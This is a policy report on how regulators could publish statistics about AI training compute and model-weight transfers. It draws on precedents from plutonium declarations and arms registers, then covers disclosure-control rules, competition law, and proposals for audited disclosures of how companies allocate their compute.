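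Hardly anyone volunteers data, but developers might still comply with a rule that made publication compulsory. The difference between Texas and Europe also suggests that secrecy is a smaller obstacle than not knowing whom to ask. ERCOT had a list of projects and an order from the governor, whereas the European consultants had to estimate how many data centres existed. Frontier developers are few and mostly well known, so the Texan experience is probably the better guide for training compute.

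The federal government hasn't begun a national survey. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), its energy statistics office, launched three voluntary pilots in March after identifying 196 companies to survey, according to EIA (2026). On 27 November it proposed a yearly form for every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 responses in 2027, each taking about nine hours, and would publish only totals. It is unclear from the notice whether replying would be compulsory, but in April the head of the EIA described a plan for a mandatory survey in a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

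The EIA would collect the answers under a law that protects information gathered for statistics and bars agencies from using it to regulate or prosecute the company that supplied it. A company therefore has less reason to distort its figures. The AI Office in Brussels can't offer the same protection, because it collects compute figures partly for enforcement. If a government wanted companies to report failed training runs or research compute candidly, it might do better to have a statistical office collect the figures and leave enforcement to another agency.

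### Declarations of civil plutonium

Plutonium can fuel power stations or nuclear weapons, so countries take an interest in how much of it other governments hold, even for peaceful purposes. In late 1997, nine countries told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they would follow common guidelines on managing it. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists them as Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each year they were to declare their civil *unirradiated* plutonium, meaning plutonium that has been separated from used fuel and not yet put back into a reactor. The declarations are voluntary, and the IAEA publishes them.

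Countries keep details of their plutonium stocks confidential mainly by declaring only national totals and rounding them, usually to the nearest 100 kilograms. A country could therefore declare the same figure two years running while its stock had changed by almost 100 kilograms, enough for twelve bombs at the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kilograms each. Rounded totals can show the direction of a large programme, but they are too coarse for detecting a small diversion. Similarly, a compute total rounded to the nearest 10^26 FLOP could hide several training runs of 10^25.

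Governments also leave gaps in their declarations. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found that Germany did not reveal how much foreign-owned plutonium it held or how much of its own was abroad, and that Belgium left out the foreign plutonium on its territory. Britain, France and Germany also declared their civil stocks of highly enriched uranium, which the guidelines do not require. The institute could identify the gaps only because the guidelines specify what a full declaration contains. An AI developer that published its training compute without an agreed format would be much harder to criticise.

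China reported its plutonium holdings to the IAEA for years. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2013) gives the holdings for the end of 2012, and the IAEA circulated another declaration in September 2016. But China has not reported since 2017, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation. Around the same time, China was expanding its capacity to produce plutonium. The foundation calculates that, political risks aside, China's civilian plants could supply plutonium for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s.

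The missing declarations are evidence, but it is easy to read too much into them. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* noted in 2021 that reports from the nine countries sometimes arrived up to a year late, so one missed date meant little, though several missed years mean more. Suppose a government with military plans for its civil plutonium would stop reporting 60% of the time, and a government without such plans would stop 20% of the time, perhaps out of general secretiveness. A failure to report would then triple the odds of a military purpose. An initial estimate of 20% would rise to about 43%, which is a good reason to ask questions but still less than an even chance.

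Journalists and researchers asked about the missing declarations. They could cite China's promise to make them, the form for doing so and the declarations it had made in earlier years. Sasakawa Peace Foundation researchers used satellite images to estimate what China no longer declared. Despite these efforts, China has not resumed its declarations.

### The arms register

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks every member state to report its yearly exports and imports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons. The UN publishes the reports. Governments give the number of weapons and the other country involved but need not specify the model, and some governments do not report.

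Because exporters and importers both report, outsiders can compare them. If one government reports sending 40 tanks and the other reports receiving 36, there may be an innocent reason, such as a December shipment that arrived in January. But somebody has a definite question to ask. The comparison works only if both governments report, which makes it very sensitive to participation. Let *p* be the share of governments that report, and suppose that exporters and importers decide independently:

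share of transfers that outsiders can match = p²

In 2024, 37% of member states reported on their arms transfers, according to the United Nations (2024). If exporters and importers each reported at that rate, independently of each other, outsiders could compare both sides' reports for only 14% of transfers and would have at least one side's report for 60%. The true figures may be higher, since a few large exporters account for most of the trade.

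More than 100 governments a year reported their arms transfers to the UN in the early 2000s. By September 2022 reporting had fallen so far that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*. The paper found that many governments lack the staff and procedures to collect the data, and that technical fixes were unlikely to be enough. It also discusses an old complaint that it is unfair for countries to have to disclose the tanks they buy abroad but not the ones they build themselves. Statistics on model weights would draw the same complaint if they counted a copy sent to Brazil but ignored a model that a country trained for itself. This is a reason to publish totals for training and transfers together.

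The United States has also left the Register, according to *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, a post by the National Association for Gun Rights, a campaign group that welcomed the decision. The United States is the world's largest arms exporter, so its customers' import reports would often have no US export reports to be checked against.

The Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement, legally requires its parties to report, but they often don't. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the treaty's members at their conference in August that only 68% of them had reported for 2024 by its cut-off date. As with European data centres, campaigners used the record of who had filed, rather than the quantities reported, to hold governments to account. The ATT Secretariat says that 31% of reports can be read only by other parties, which would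 leave fewer than half of the members with a public report. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute that analyses the reports, can use only the public ones.

Participation rates can also mislead. The treaty reporting rate for 2021 rose from 62% to 72% as late reports came in. The share of treaty reports passed on to the UN rose from 51% in 2023 to 59% in 2025 because the ATT Secretariat received fewer reports. Its figures show that 41 were passed on in both years.

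### Applying this to compute and weights

Matching and stocktaking work for tanks and plutonium because a thing that has left one place is no longer there. Nuclear accountants use this to check a plant:

expected stock = opening stock + production + receipts − shipments − losses

If the measured stock is lower than expected, some material is missing or somebody has made a mistake. Chip time obeys a similar rule. A cluster has a fixed number of chip-hours in a month, and an hour spent on one training run can't also go to another. Weights do not obey it, because a developer that sends a copy abroad still has the original:

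| Quantity | Who else has a record | Does sending it reduce the sender's stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The power supplier | Yes |
| Plutonium | The recipient | Yes |
| Tanks | The importing government | Yes |
| Chip time | The cloud company, if the developer rents | Yes |
| Weights, authorised copy | The recipient | No |
| Weights, stolen copy | Only the thief | No |

Records kept by a second party, such as a cloud provider, can expose a false report of compute use. A developer that reported only a tenth of the chip-hours it rented would have to explain why the provider's records showed ten times as many.

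For weights, matching is useful only for authorised transfers. Suppose a developer reports twelve copies sent abroad and the recipients report eleven. Officials can find the twelfth, and may discover that a customer didn't know it had to report. But if an employee at one data centre secretly makes a thirteenth copy, the developer and all the recipients can report honestly and the two totals will still agree. When officials publish totals that agree, they should warn that this is evidence of good bookkeeping but doesn't show that the weights are secure.

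Matching would at least be easier to organise for closed weights than for tanks. The Register depends on the cooperation of nearly 200 governments, while a few dozen companies probably make and host most copies of the largest closed models. An exporting country could also require foreign recipients to report as a condition of receiving the weights. If 95% of companies on each side reported, officials could match 90% of transfers, according to the simple formula.

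China's missing declarations were informative because everyone knew it was supposed to make them and when. If developers only have to report training runs above a compute threshold, a developer that doesn't report might not have trained anything large enough. Officials should therefore require a *nil return*, a short statement that there is nothing to report, and publish how many companies owed a report and how many filed one. Texas won't list the projects that refuse to publish their answers, which spares them embarrassment but removes most of the pressure to agree to publication.

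## Worked example: publishing a total when five developers report

Statistical offices have long had to publish figures on industries that a few companies dominate. To stop readers from working out one company's figure from a published table, they use a set of rules called *statistical disclosure control*. An invented case shows how the rules would apply to training compute. Five developers report how much they used in a year, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

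| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 20 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 40 |

A regulator wants to publish the total training compute reported by five developers, 4×10^26 FLOP. Leaving out their names protects none of them, because everyone in the industry knows who they are and roughly how they rank.

### The number of companies

If only one company reports, the total is its figure. If two report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The usual minimum is therefore three, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025). The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) explains that British law is stricter on one point, forbidding officials to reveal how many businesses contributed to a figure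 if there were fewer than five. A total from five developers meets both rules.

Requiring a minimum number of developers only prevents readers from calculating one developer's figure exactly. If one developer used 99% of the compute and fifty others shared the rest, the total would meet the minimum, but readers could still use it to estimate the large developer's figure to within about 1%. Statisticians therefore also check how the total is divided among the developers.

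### Dominance and the p-percent rule

Under a *dominance rule*, officials withhold a total if the largest *n* companies account for more than *k* per cent of it. The Government Analysis Function gives example limits of 60% or 75% for the largest company and 90% for the largest two. Developer A has 50% of the total, and A and B together have 80%, so their shares are within all three limits.

The *p-percent rule* starts from what a rival could calculate. B can subtract its own 12 from 40 and conclude that A used at most 28. The true figure is 20, so B's limit is 40% too high. Officials withhold the total if this error would be less than *p* per cent:

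withhold if total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

The left side is 40 − 20 − 12 = 8. With *p* set at 10, the right side is 2, so the regulator can publish the total. British offices typically choose a *p* between 5 and 25, and the total would pass at any value in that range.

The rule tests only B's estimate of A because no other company acting alone can get as close to a rival's figure:

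| Who subtracts | Whose figure | Upper limit | True figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| C | A | 35 | 20 | 75% |
| A | B | 20 | 12 | 67% |
| B | A | 28 | 20 | 40% |
| B and C together | A | 23 | 20 | 15% |
| B, C and D together | A | 21 | 20 | 5% |

sdcTools prefers the p-percent rule to dominance, as does an older American guide, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005). A dominance rule for the top two companies compares the same remainder of 8 with the whole total instead of with A's figure, which can make it too strict. Suppose an office withheld any total in which two companies had more than 75%. The corresponding *p* is 33. The five-developer total would fail the dominance rule but pass the p-percent rule, since B's estimate of A is 40% out.

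Both guides also tell officials to keep the value of *p* secret. In the American guide's example, an agency withholds a figure of 100 and ensures that nobody can calculate it more closely than 20% either way. A reader calculates from the rest of the table that the figure lies between 80 and 120. If the reader also knows that the agency uses 20%, the figure must be 100. A regulator of AI developers should therefore announce which rule it uses but not the value of *p*. Outsiders then can't check whether the regulator was right to withhold a figure, so an independent auditor should be able to.

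### What rivals already know

The simple p-percent rule assumes that B knows very little about C, D and E. That assumption is optimistic for AI, because if those three release open-weight models and disclose how much training text they used, B can estimate their compute with the six-operations formula.

Statisticians handle this with the *pq rule*, in which *q* is how closely B can estimate the smaller companies' combined figure, here 8, before publication. If B can estimate it to within 40%, its error is at most 3.2, or 16% of A's figure, and the total still passes at *p* = 10. If B can estimate it to within 20%, its error is at most 1.6, or 8% of A's figure, and the total fails. The cutoff is *q* = 25. B might well estimate more closely than that for models the others have released, but probably not for a yearly total that includes unreleased models.

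Rivals could also pool their figures. Together, B and C can work out that A's compute is at most 23, which is 15% too high. The total therefore passes at *p* = 10 but would fail at *p* = 20. The Government Analysis Function accepts this risk as low for separately owned businesses. sdcTools calls such a coalition rather theoretical, but adds that a financial adviser to several companies could do the same calculation. In AI, a cloud provider is in a similar position. Amazon trains its own models and built Anthropic's largest data centre, so it probably knows a good deal about two developers' compute without colluding with anyone. A regulator should test for a coalition of at least two.

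Ownership matters for the same reason. If A bought C, the largest figure would become 25 and the remainder would shrink to 3. B's estimate of the merged company's figure would be only 12% too high, even though the same five laboratories would still be reporting. The regulator should add up the figures for each corporate group before it applies the rule.

A developer that publishes its own figure can weaken the protection of the others. Suppose A publishes its figure of 20. Before that, the closest estimate anyone could make of B's figure was A's, also 20, which is 67% too high. Now C can subtract both A's figure and its own from the total and conclude that B's is no more than 15, which is 25% too high. If B and C then publish as well, D and E can calculate each other's figures exactly. The regulator therefore has to repeat the test whenever a developer discloses something, as listed companies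 increasingly will.

A developer can also give written consent to a table that might expose it. In European trade statistics, only companies that ask for protection receive it, because the standard rules would blank out so much of the detail. That approach could suit a table of weight transfers, where many cells would be small, but the leading AI developers would surely all ask for protection.

### A quarter that fails

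Suppose the regulator wants quarterly totals. C and D train nothing in the third quarter, and the figures for the year look like this:

| Quarter | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Error in B's estimate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 64% |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 70% |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 5% |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 34% |
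| Year | 20 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 40% |

In the third quarter, B subtracts its own 4 from the total of 10.3 and learns that A used at most 6.3, which is only 5% above the true figure of 6. The total therefore fails at *p* = 10, and the regulator must withhold it. A rule requiring at least three contributors would have allowed publication, since three companies contributed. So would a dominance rule based only on the largest company's share, since A has 58% of the total.

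Leaving the third quarter blank isn't enough, because anyone can subtract the other three quarters from 40 and recover 10.3. The regulator would also have to withhold another quarter, which statisticians call *secondary suppression*. In larger tables, a single unsafe figure can require up to three more blanks.

A better solution is to redesign the table so that the regulator publishes the first two quarters separately and the third and fourth as one figure. That combined figure is 20, of which A used 11 and B used 7. B can subtract its own 7 and conclude that A used at most 13, which is 18% too high. If the regulator expects quiet quarters to be common, it should publish half-year totals from the start, because readers could infer from a sudden change in format that a developer had stopped training.

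The previous section recommended that developers with nothing to report file a nil return. The regulator can safely publish that all five filed. If it added that only three had used any compute, B would know that almost all of the total outside its own share belonged to one rival.

### Subtracting one table from another

Two totals that are each safe to publish can together reveal one company's figure. E is the only developer in its country. The regulator publishes a world total of 40 and, in another table, a total of 39 for all countries except E's. Both totals pass the p-percent rule easily, but the difference between them, 1, is E's exact figure. Statisticians call this *differencing*. It can happen by accident, for example when someone files a freedom-of-information request for a slightly different group of companies.

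The Government Analysis Function recommends using the same categories in every table. For AI, that would mean fixing a few groups of countries and never publishing two totals that differ by only one developer. Corrections can also reveal a single developer's figure. If D files late and the regulator raises its published total from 38 to 40, readers can work out that D used 2. It would be safer to save corrections for the next yearly edition and make several at once.

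Two governments can also reveal a company's figure together, even if each follows its own rules. If the EU published a total for A to D and the United States published one for all five, readers could subtract the first from the second to get E's figure. The two governments would need to agree on which companies to include before either published.

### Rounding, bands, delay and averages

Regulators can publish less precise or less recent figures instead of withholding them. *Rounding* to the nearest 10 turns both 40 and 39 into 40, which hides E's contribution. Rounding can also make the third-quarter total safe to publish. If the regulator rounds 10.3 to the nearest 5, readers know only that the true total is between 7.5 and 12.5, so the lowest upper limit B can put on A's 6 is 8.5. But if the yearly total grew from 36 to 44, an increase of 22%, the regulator would publish 40 both times.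 That loss of detail is tolerable while compute grows several-fold a year but serious if growth slows.

*Bands* are a coarser kind of rounding, and the European training-data summaries show that a very wide band can be useless. Bands work better for counts. The regulator could say that two developers used more than 10^26 FLOP in the year and three used between 10^25 and 10^26. However, readers will combine these counts with the total. B now knows that C, D and E used at least 1 each, so it can cut its upper limit for A from 28 to 25. Its error falls from 40% to 25%, and a total that had passed comfortably becomes borderline at the strict end of the British range. The regulator therefore has to test all the figures it plans to publish together.

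*Delay* protects developers' plans, because a rival can do little about a training run that finished a year ago. But if compute grows fivefold a year, a year-old total may be only a fifth of the current one, which makes it out of date for anyone overseeing the industry. Delay also doesn't protect a secret that keeps its value, such as an efficient training method that a rival could infer from a low compute figure.

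A *moving average* smooths out single runs. The average of the four quarters above is 10. If the next quarter comes to 15.2 and replaces the first quarter's 11.2, the published average rises only 10%, to 11, although compute is 36% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier. The average also protects the new figure poorly, because a reader who knows the old 11.2 can add four times the rise in the average to it and get exactly 15.2.

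An ordinary average gives no more protection than a total, since readers can multiply 8 by five developers. The median is worse. It is 5, which is C's own figure, and the maximum is A's. (Publishing shares in place of amounts raises different problems.)

### Adding random noise

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to a statistic so that the result hardly depends on any one contributor. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it, according to NIST, the American standards agency. A lack of standards has made vendors' claims about it hard to judge, so *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out how organisations should assess them.

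The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For every possible published result:

probability with the developer's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. At ε = 1, including a developer can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most 2.7. A reader therefore learns very little about that developer from the result, whatever else the reader knows. The guarantee's main advantage over the p-percent rule is that coalitions and earlier disclosures don't weaken it.

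To achieve it, the regulator first caps the amount that one developer can contribute to the total. It then adds noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. The typical size of the noise depends on the cap:

standard deviation = √2 × cap ÷ ε

The cap must be at least 20 to count all of A's compute. With ε = 1, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 28, which is too large for a total of 40 to be useful. The published figure would be below 20 or above 60 more than a third of the time, and negative about one time in 15. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 would take an ε of about 14, which offers almost no guarantee of privacy because it allows a developer's presence to make a result over a million times more likely.

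The method is much better suited to large populations. If 1,000 developers used 8 each, the total would be 8,000 and the same noise would barely affect it, but no country has that many frontier developers.

Counts need less noise because adding or removing one model changes a count of models by one. Protecting a single model at ε = 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so a count of 30 would still be useful. But that much noise doesn't hide a company with several models. If a developer might have up to six models in the count, protecting all of them takes a standard deviation of about 8.5. The regulator also can't keep publishing the same count with fresh noise, because averaging the versions would gradually cancel out the noise.

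There is no need to hide models that are already on sale. Noise would be more useful for a count of large models that companies have trained but kept private, if there were ever enough of them.

### Computing a total without seeing the figures

Developers may not trust a regulator with exact figures. *Secure multi-party computation* lets them calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone. In a simple version, each developer splits its figure into five random pieces that add up to it. E might split its 1 into 731, −402, 88, −950 and 534. Each developer keeps one of its pieces and sends one to each of the other four. It then adds up the five pieces it holds and announces the result. The five results add up to 40, the total of the original figures.

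This method hides each developer's figure from the others. (In practice the arithmetic wraps round at a very large number, as a clock does at twelve, so the pieces give no hint of the figures they came from.) But it doesn't limit what a developer can infer from the total. B knows that the total is 40 and that its own figure is 12, so A's can be no more than 28. In the third quarter, even a flawless calculation would give a total of 10.3, from which B could work out A's figure to within 5%.

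The developers could build the p-percent rule into the calculation, so that it produced the total when the rule allowed and the word "withheld" otherwise. But a developer could still enter 2 instead of 20, making the total wrong, and the regulator would have no individual figures to check against electricity bills or cloud records. For accountability, it is usually better for the regulator to hold the figures and protect them. Secure computation makes more sense between governments that want a joint total but won't exchange their companies' data.

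### Competition law

Unlike disclosure rules, which protect A from B, competition law protects customers from A and B together, since companies that know each other's output can more easily limit it or raise prices. Consent is therefore no defence, because the law is meant to prevent exchanges of figures that both developers may want.

The Agri Stats case is the best recent guide to where American antitrust enforcers draw the line on information sharing. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected prices, output and costs from meat processors and sent them detailed reports on one another, but refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocers. The Justice Department and six states alleged that this helped the processors raise prices and cut output. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the case was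 unusual because the plaintiffs challenged the exchange of information itself, not a secret agreement behind it.

The parties proposed a settlement on 7 May 2026, with no admission of wrongdoing. If the court approved it, Agri Stats could report sales data only in aggregated or statistical form. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*, the data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if it reflected production decisions. The company could not rank contributors or show how many had contributed to a figure, and it would have to sell its reports to meat buyers as well as producers.

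These terms bind only Agri Stats, but a training run is arguably a production decision, so 90 days after the end of a quarter is a sensible minimum wait for compute totals. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, suggests that data counts as historical if it is several times older than the industry's usual contracts or pricing cycles. If the equivalent for AI is a training run of two to four months, this test suggests a longer wait of about a year.

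American companies used to have firmer guidance. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) lists the conditions of an old safe harbour for surveys of competitors: a third party ran the survey, the data was fairly old, and the results combined enough contributors to hide each one. The original text required at least five contributors, none with more than 25% of the figure, so A's 50% would have failed. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023 and their broader guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had no draft to show, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

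Aggregation alone doesn't make an exchange legal. In March 2026 the Justice Department told a court that plaintiffs need not prove that competitors exchanged individual figures, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The European Union similarly treats capacity and production data as sensitive and warns that even totals can help companies collude in a tight, stable oligopoly. Five frontier developers are a tight group, but their ranking changes too often for the group to be called stable.

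One of the European objections is that shared data lets members of a cartel check whether anyone is cheating. Suppose the five developers had agreed to hold their compute steady. If the total rose by 10 while B's figure stayed the same, B would know that another developer had broken the agreement. Competition lawyers see that as a danger, but people who want developers to agree on limits for safety reasons would call it verification. Companies that want such an agreement should probably ask a government to authorise it and run the statistics, instead of circulating figures among themselves.

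A public total from a regulator is much safer than a report that an industry body sends only to its members. According to the European note, information readily accessible to everyone is usually not commercially sensitive. Everyone should get the total at the same time, and the developers should not meet privately afterwards to discuss which of them caused the increase.

### Sorting the figures

The table below applies these tests to the main candidates for publication. "Now" means in the next regular release. Each total would still have to pass the disclosure rules every time it is published.

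| Figure | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that owed a report, and how many filed | Now | Shows whether the scheme works and reveals no amounts |
| Released models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Now | The models are already public |
| Weight transfers by broad group of countries | Now | Broad groups hide customers and sites |
| Yearly total of training compute | Late, rounded | Passes the p-percent rule; delay limits its use to rivals |
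| Quarterly totals | Late, merged into half-years if necessary | One quiet quarter can expose the largest developer |
| Compute of a named, released model | Late, in a band | An exact figure helps rivals infer its cost and dataset size |
| Largest training run of the year | Late, in a band | It is a single developer's figure |
| Thefts of model weights | Late, as a yearly count | An early count could warn a thief that the victim had noticed |
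| Each developer's exact compute | Confidential, unless it consents | Reveals spending and strategy, and weakens protection for the others |
| Median compute per developer | Confidential | With five developers, it is C's exact figure |
| Developers with any compute in a quarter, if fewer than five | Confidential | Helps the second-largest estimate the largest |
| Dates and sizes of planned runs | Confidential | Rivals could coordinate or change their plans, and attackers could prepare |
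| Sites that hold copies of closed weights | Confidential | Tells a thief where to look |

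## Publishing how a company divides its computing

In November 2026, two related proposals asked each frontier company to publish, under its own name, how it divides its computing among research, customers and other uses. Unlike the totals in the previous section, these disclosures would not protect companies by combining their figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argued for them on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026) described how a company could produce one. No company appears to have published such a disclosure yet, although Anthropic let METR examine internal compute data this autumn.

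### From workload logs to published shares

The company would begin with a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each workload, such as a training job or a batch of customers' questions, would have an entry giving the type of chip and the time it ran. An entry for a research job would also name the job's owner and link to the code and datasets. For *inference*, running a model to get answers, the entry would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry would identify the agent. Dean and Larsen would also have the company keep transcripts, except for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

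The next step is to convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. By peak speed, an hour on an A100 equals about 0.31 hours on an H100. But serving a model often depends more on how fast a chip moves data than on how fast it calculates, so a company might reasonably choose a higher ratio, such as 0.6. If it used a million H100-hours for research and a million A100-hours to serve customers, research would take 76% of its compute at the first ratio and 63% at the second. The disclosure should therefore include the conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend.

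Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the workloads. *Capabilities* compute covers anything that helps make models more capable: experiments on algorithms and data, training, and the company's own use of models for this work. The company would also estimate how much hardware was idle because it was spare, broken or newly installed.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 7% is idle, 4% goes to research with little effect on capabilities, and 4% goes to classifiers that detect misuse. The remaining 2% serves customers but produces material the company later uses for training, and adding it to the 64% gives 66% for capabilities. In their companion example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

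Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the shares every two weeks, with an account of the method, the likely errors and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If *f* is the share of that compute that really belongs under capabilities, then:

chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − f)^30

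The chance that a report includes at least one mislabelled project is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45% if a fiftieth is. Over three reports in a row, the 45% chance would rise to 84%. Somebody still has to recognise the mislabelled project from a short description.

An outside auditor would check each disclosure. Companies could start by putting the figures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, but Dean and Larsen want them to soon move the figures to financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false statements. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves.

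### Reading the shares

A company's total compute doesn't show whether it is mostly answering customers or building its next model. Shares do, and a series of them would show which activity was gaining. Reading them without the total can be misleading, though, as this invented company shows:

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, in thousands of H100-equivalents | 100 | 400 |
| Compute for capabilities research | 64 | 160 |
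| Share for capabilities research | 64% | 40% |

Someone who saw only the last row would think the company had cut back on research, when its research compute had grown 2.5-fold. Publishing the total too would prevent this mistake, but it would show rivals how much compute each share represents. The total may not stay secret for long anyway, because Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large data centres. If a company's only computing were the equivalent of the 700,000 H100s at New Carlisle, a 64% share for capabilities would mean about 450,000 of them were used for that work.

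The main category is also too broad for some questions because it combines the final training run with the experiments that come before it. METR and Tadepalli disagree about the role of compute for experiments, so a separate line for experiments would help. A line for research jobs that AI agents started would also help. The proposed logs could supply that figure, which is close to what California's agencies want companies to disclose.

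### Why slowing AI would need these records

Lifland wants companies to *pace* AI development, meaning to delay models that reach a given level of capability. He argues that nearly every way of doing this, other than switching off the chips, requires verified records of how companies use their compute. For example, if a rule required companies to wait before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to distinguish internal workloads from customers' workloads and check that no internal workload was running the model. The auditor would also have to know that the company had no other chips on which to run it.

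Rules requiring safeguards, such as better monitoring of AI agents, raise the same difficulty. To enforce them, a regulator might stop a company from training large models until the safeguards were in place, and would then need to know what all the company's data centres were doing. This is a convincing argument for giving auditors access, but a weaker one for publishing the results. Lifland accepts that public disclosure is desirable but not essential.

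He also thinks that delaying training runs is not enough if research continues, because better algorithms would accumulate during the delay and the next run would benefit from all of them at once. He calls this a *software overhang*. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a one-year delay lets the next run achieve what would have taken three times the compute. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, six weeks of research would be worth about 14% more compute.

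A limit on research compute would address this directly. One of Lifland's examples is a 10% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research. Under that cap, a company that quadrupled its compute could also quadruple the compute it uses for research, so a regulator that wanted to hold research steady would have to cap the amount of research compute instead.

### How accurate the figures would be

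The amount and allocation of compute are among the few things about AI development that outsiders can verify now or in the near future, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers. Compute is measurable, and only a few companies have very much of it. Dean and Larsen are more cautious, because companies could misreport their allocation. They think the basic method above is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would be under much more pressure to cheat.

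They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. This figure is their estimate, not a measured result. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the 64% for capabilities research could be anything from 58% to 70%. That is accurate enough to show a company's priorities or to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%. It would be a poor check on a 10% cap, since a company that reported 10% might be using 16%.

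Six per cent of the New Carlisle data centre's computing would come to 42,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak could perform 1.3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An audit with this margin could therefore miss an entire training run above California's threshold, so regulators would still need separate reports on individual runs.

Capabilities research and safety research also overlap. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and they count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a company to pass off ordinary research as safety work, but it also means the 4% in their example doesn't measure how much the company spends on safety. Newspapers would very likely report it as if it did, and a company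 worried about its ranking might avoid useful safety research that would count as capabilities research.

Rivals could also learn from the published figures. If the share of a company's computing used for research jumped from 50% to 70%, they could guess that a big training run had begun, months before any release. Publishing every two weeks would also release data much sooner than the 90-day wait in the Agri Stats settlement. A company could instead report to its auditor every two weeks and publish quarterly figures three months later. The delay would matter very little to the public except in an emergency, and then the auditor could alert the government.

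Auditing would be demanding. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a company on the proposed schedule would have published five disclosures in that time. Most of the effort would probably go into setting up the logs and learning how the company works, so a permanent team would make more sense than a new investigation each time.

Anthropic already hosts such a team, though not to audit compute. In October it gave six METR employees office space and access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or its models' architecture. An auditor of compute shares would probably need to see a little of both, to confirm that a workload served customers or to judge what an experiment was for.

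Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. An auditor on those terms would be of little use to the public, because the company could suppress an unfavourable finding. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. Companies still choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies it evaluates have given it access and free use of their models.

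### What METR found at Anthropic

Separately from that arrangement, METR reviewed research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company gave METR figures on training compute in each area of its work, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data.

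Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The confidence interval for the benchmark estimate of 1.9 understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

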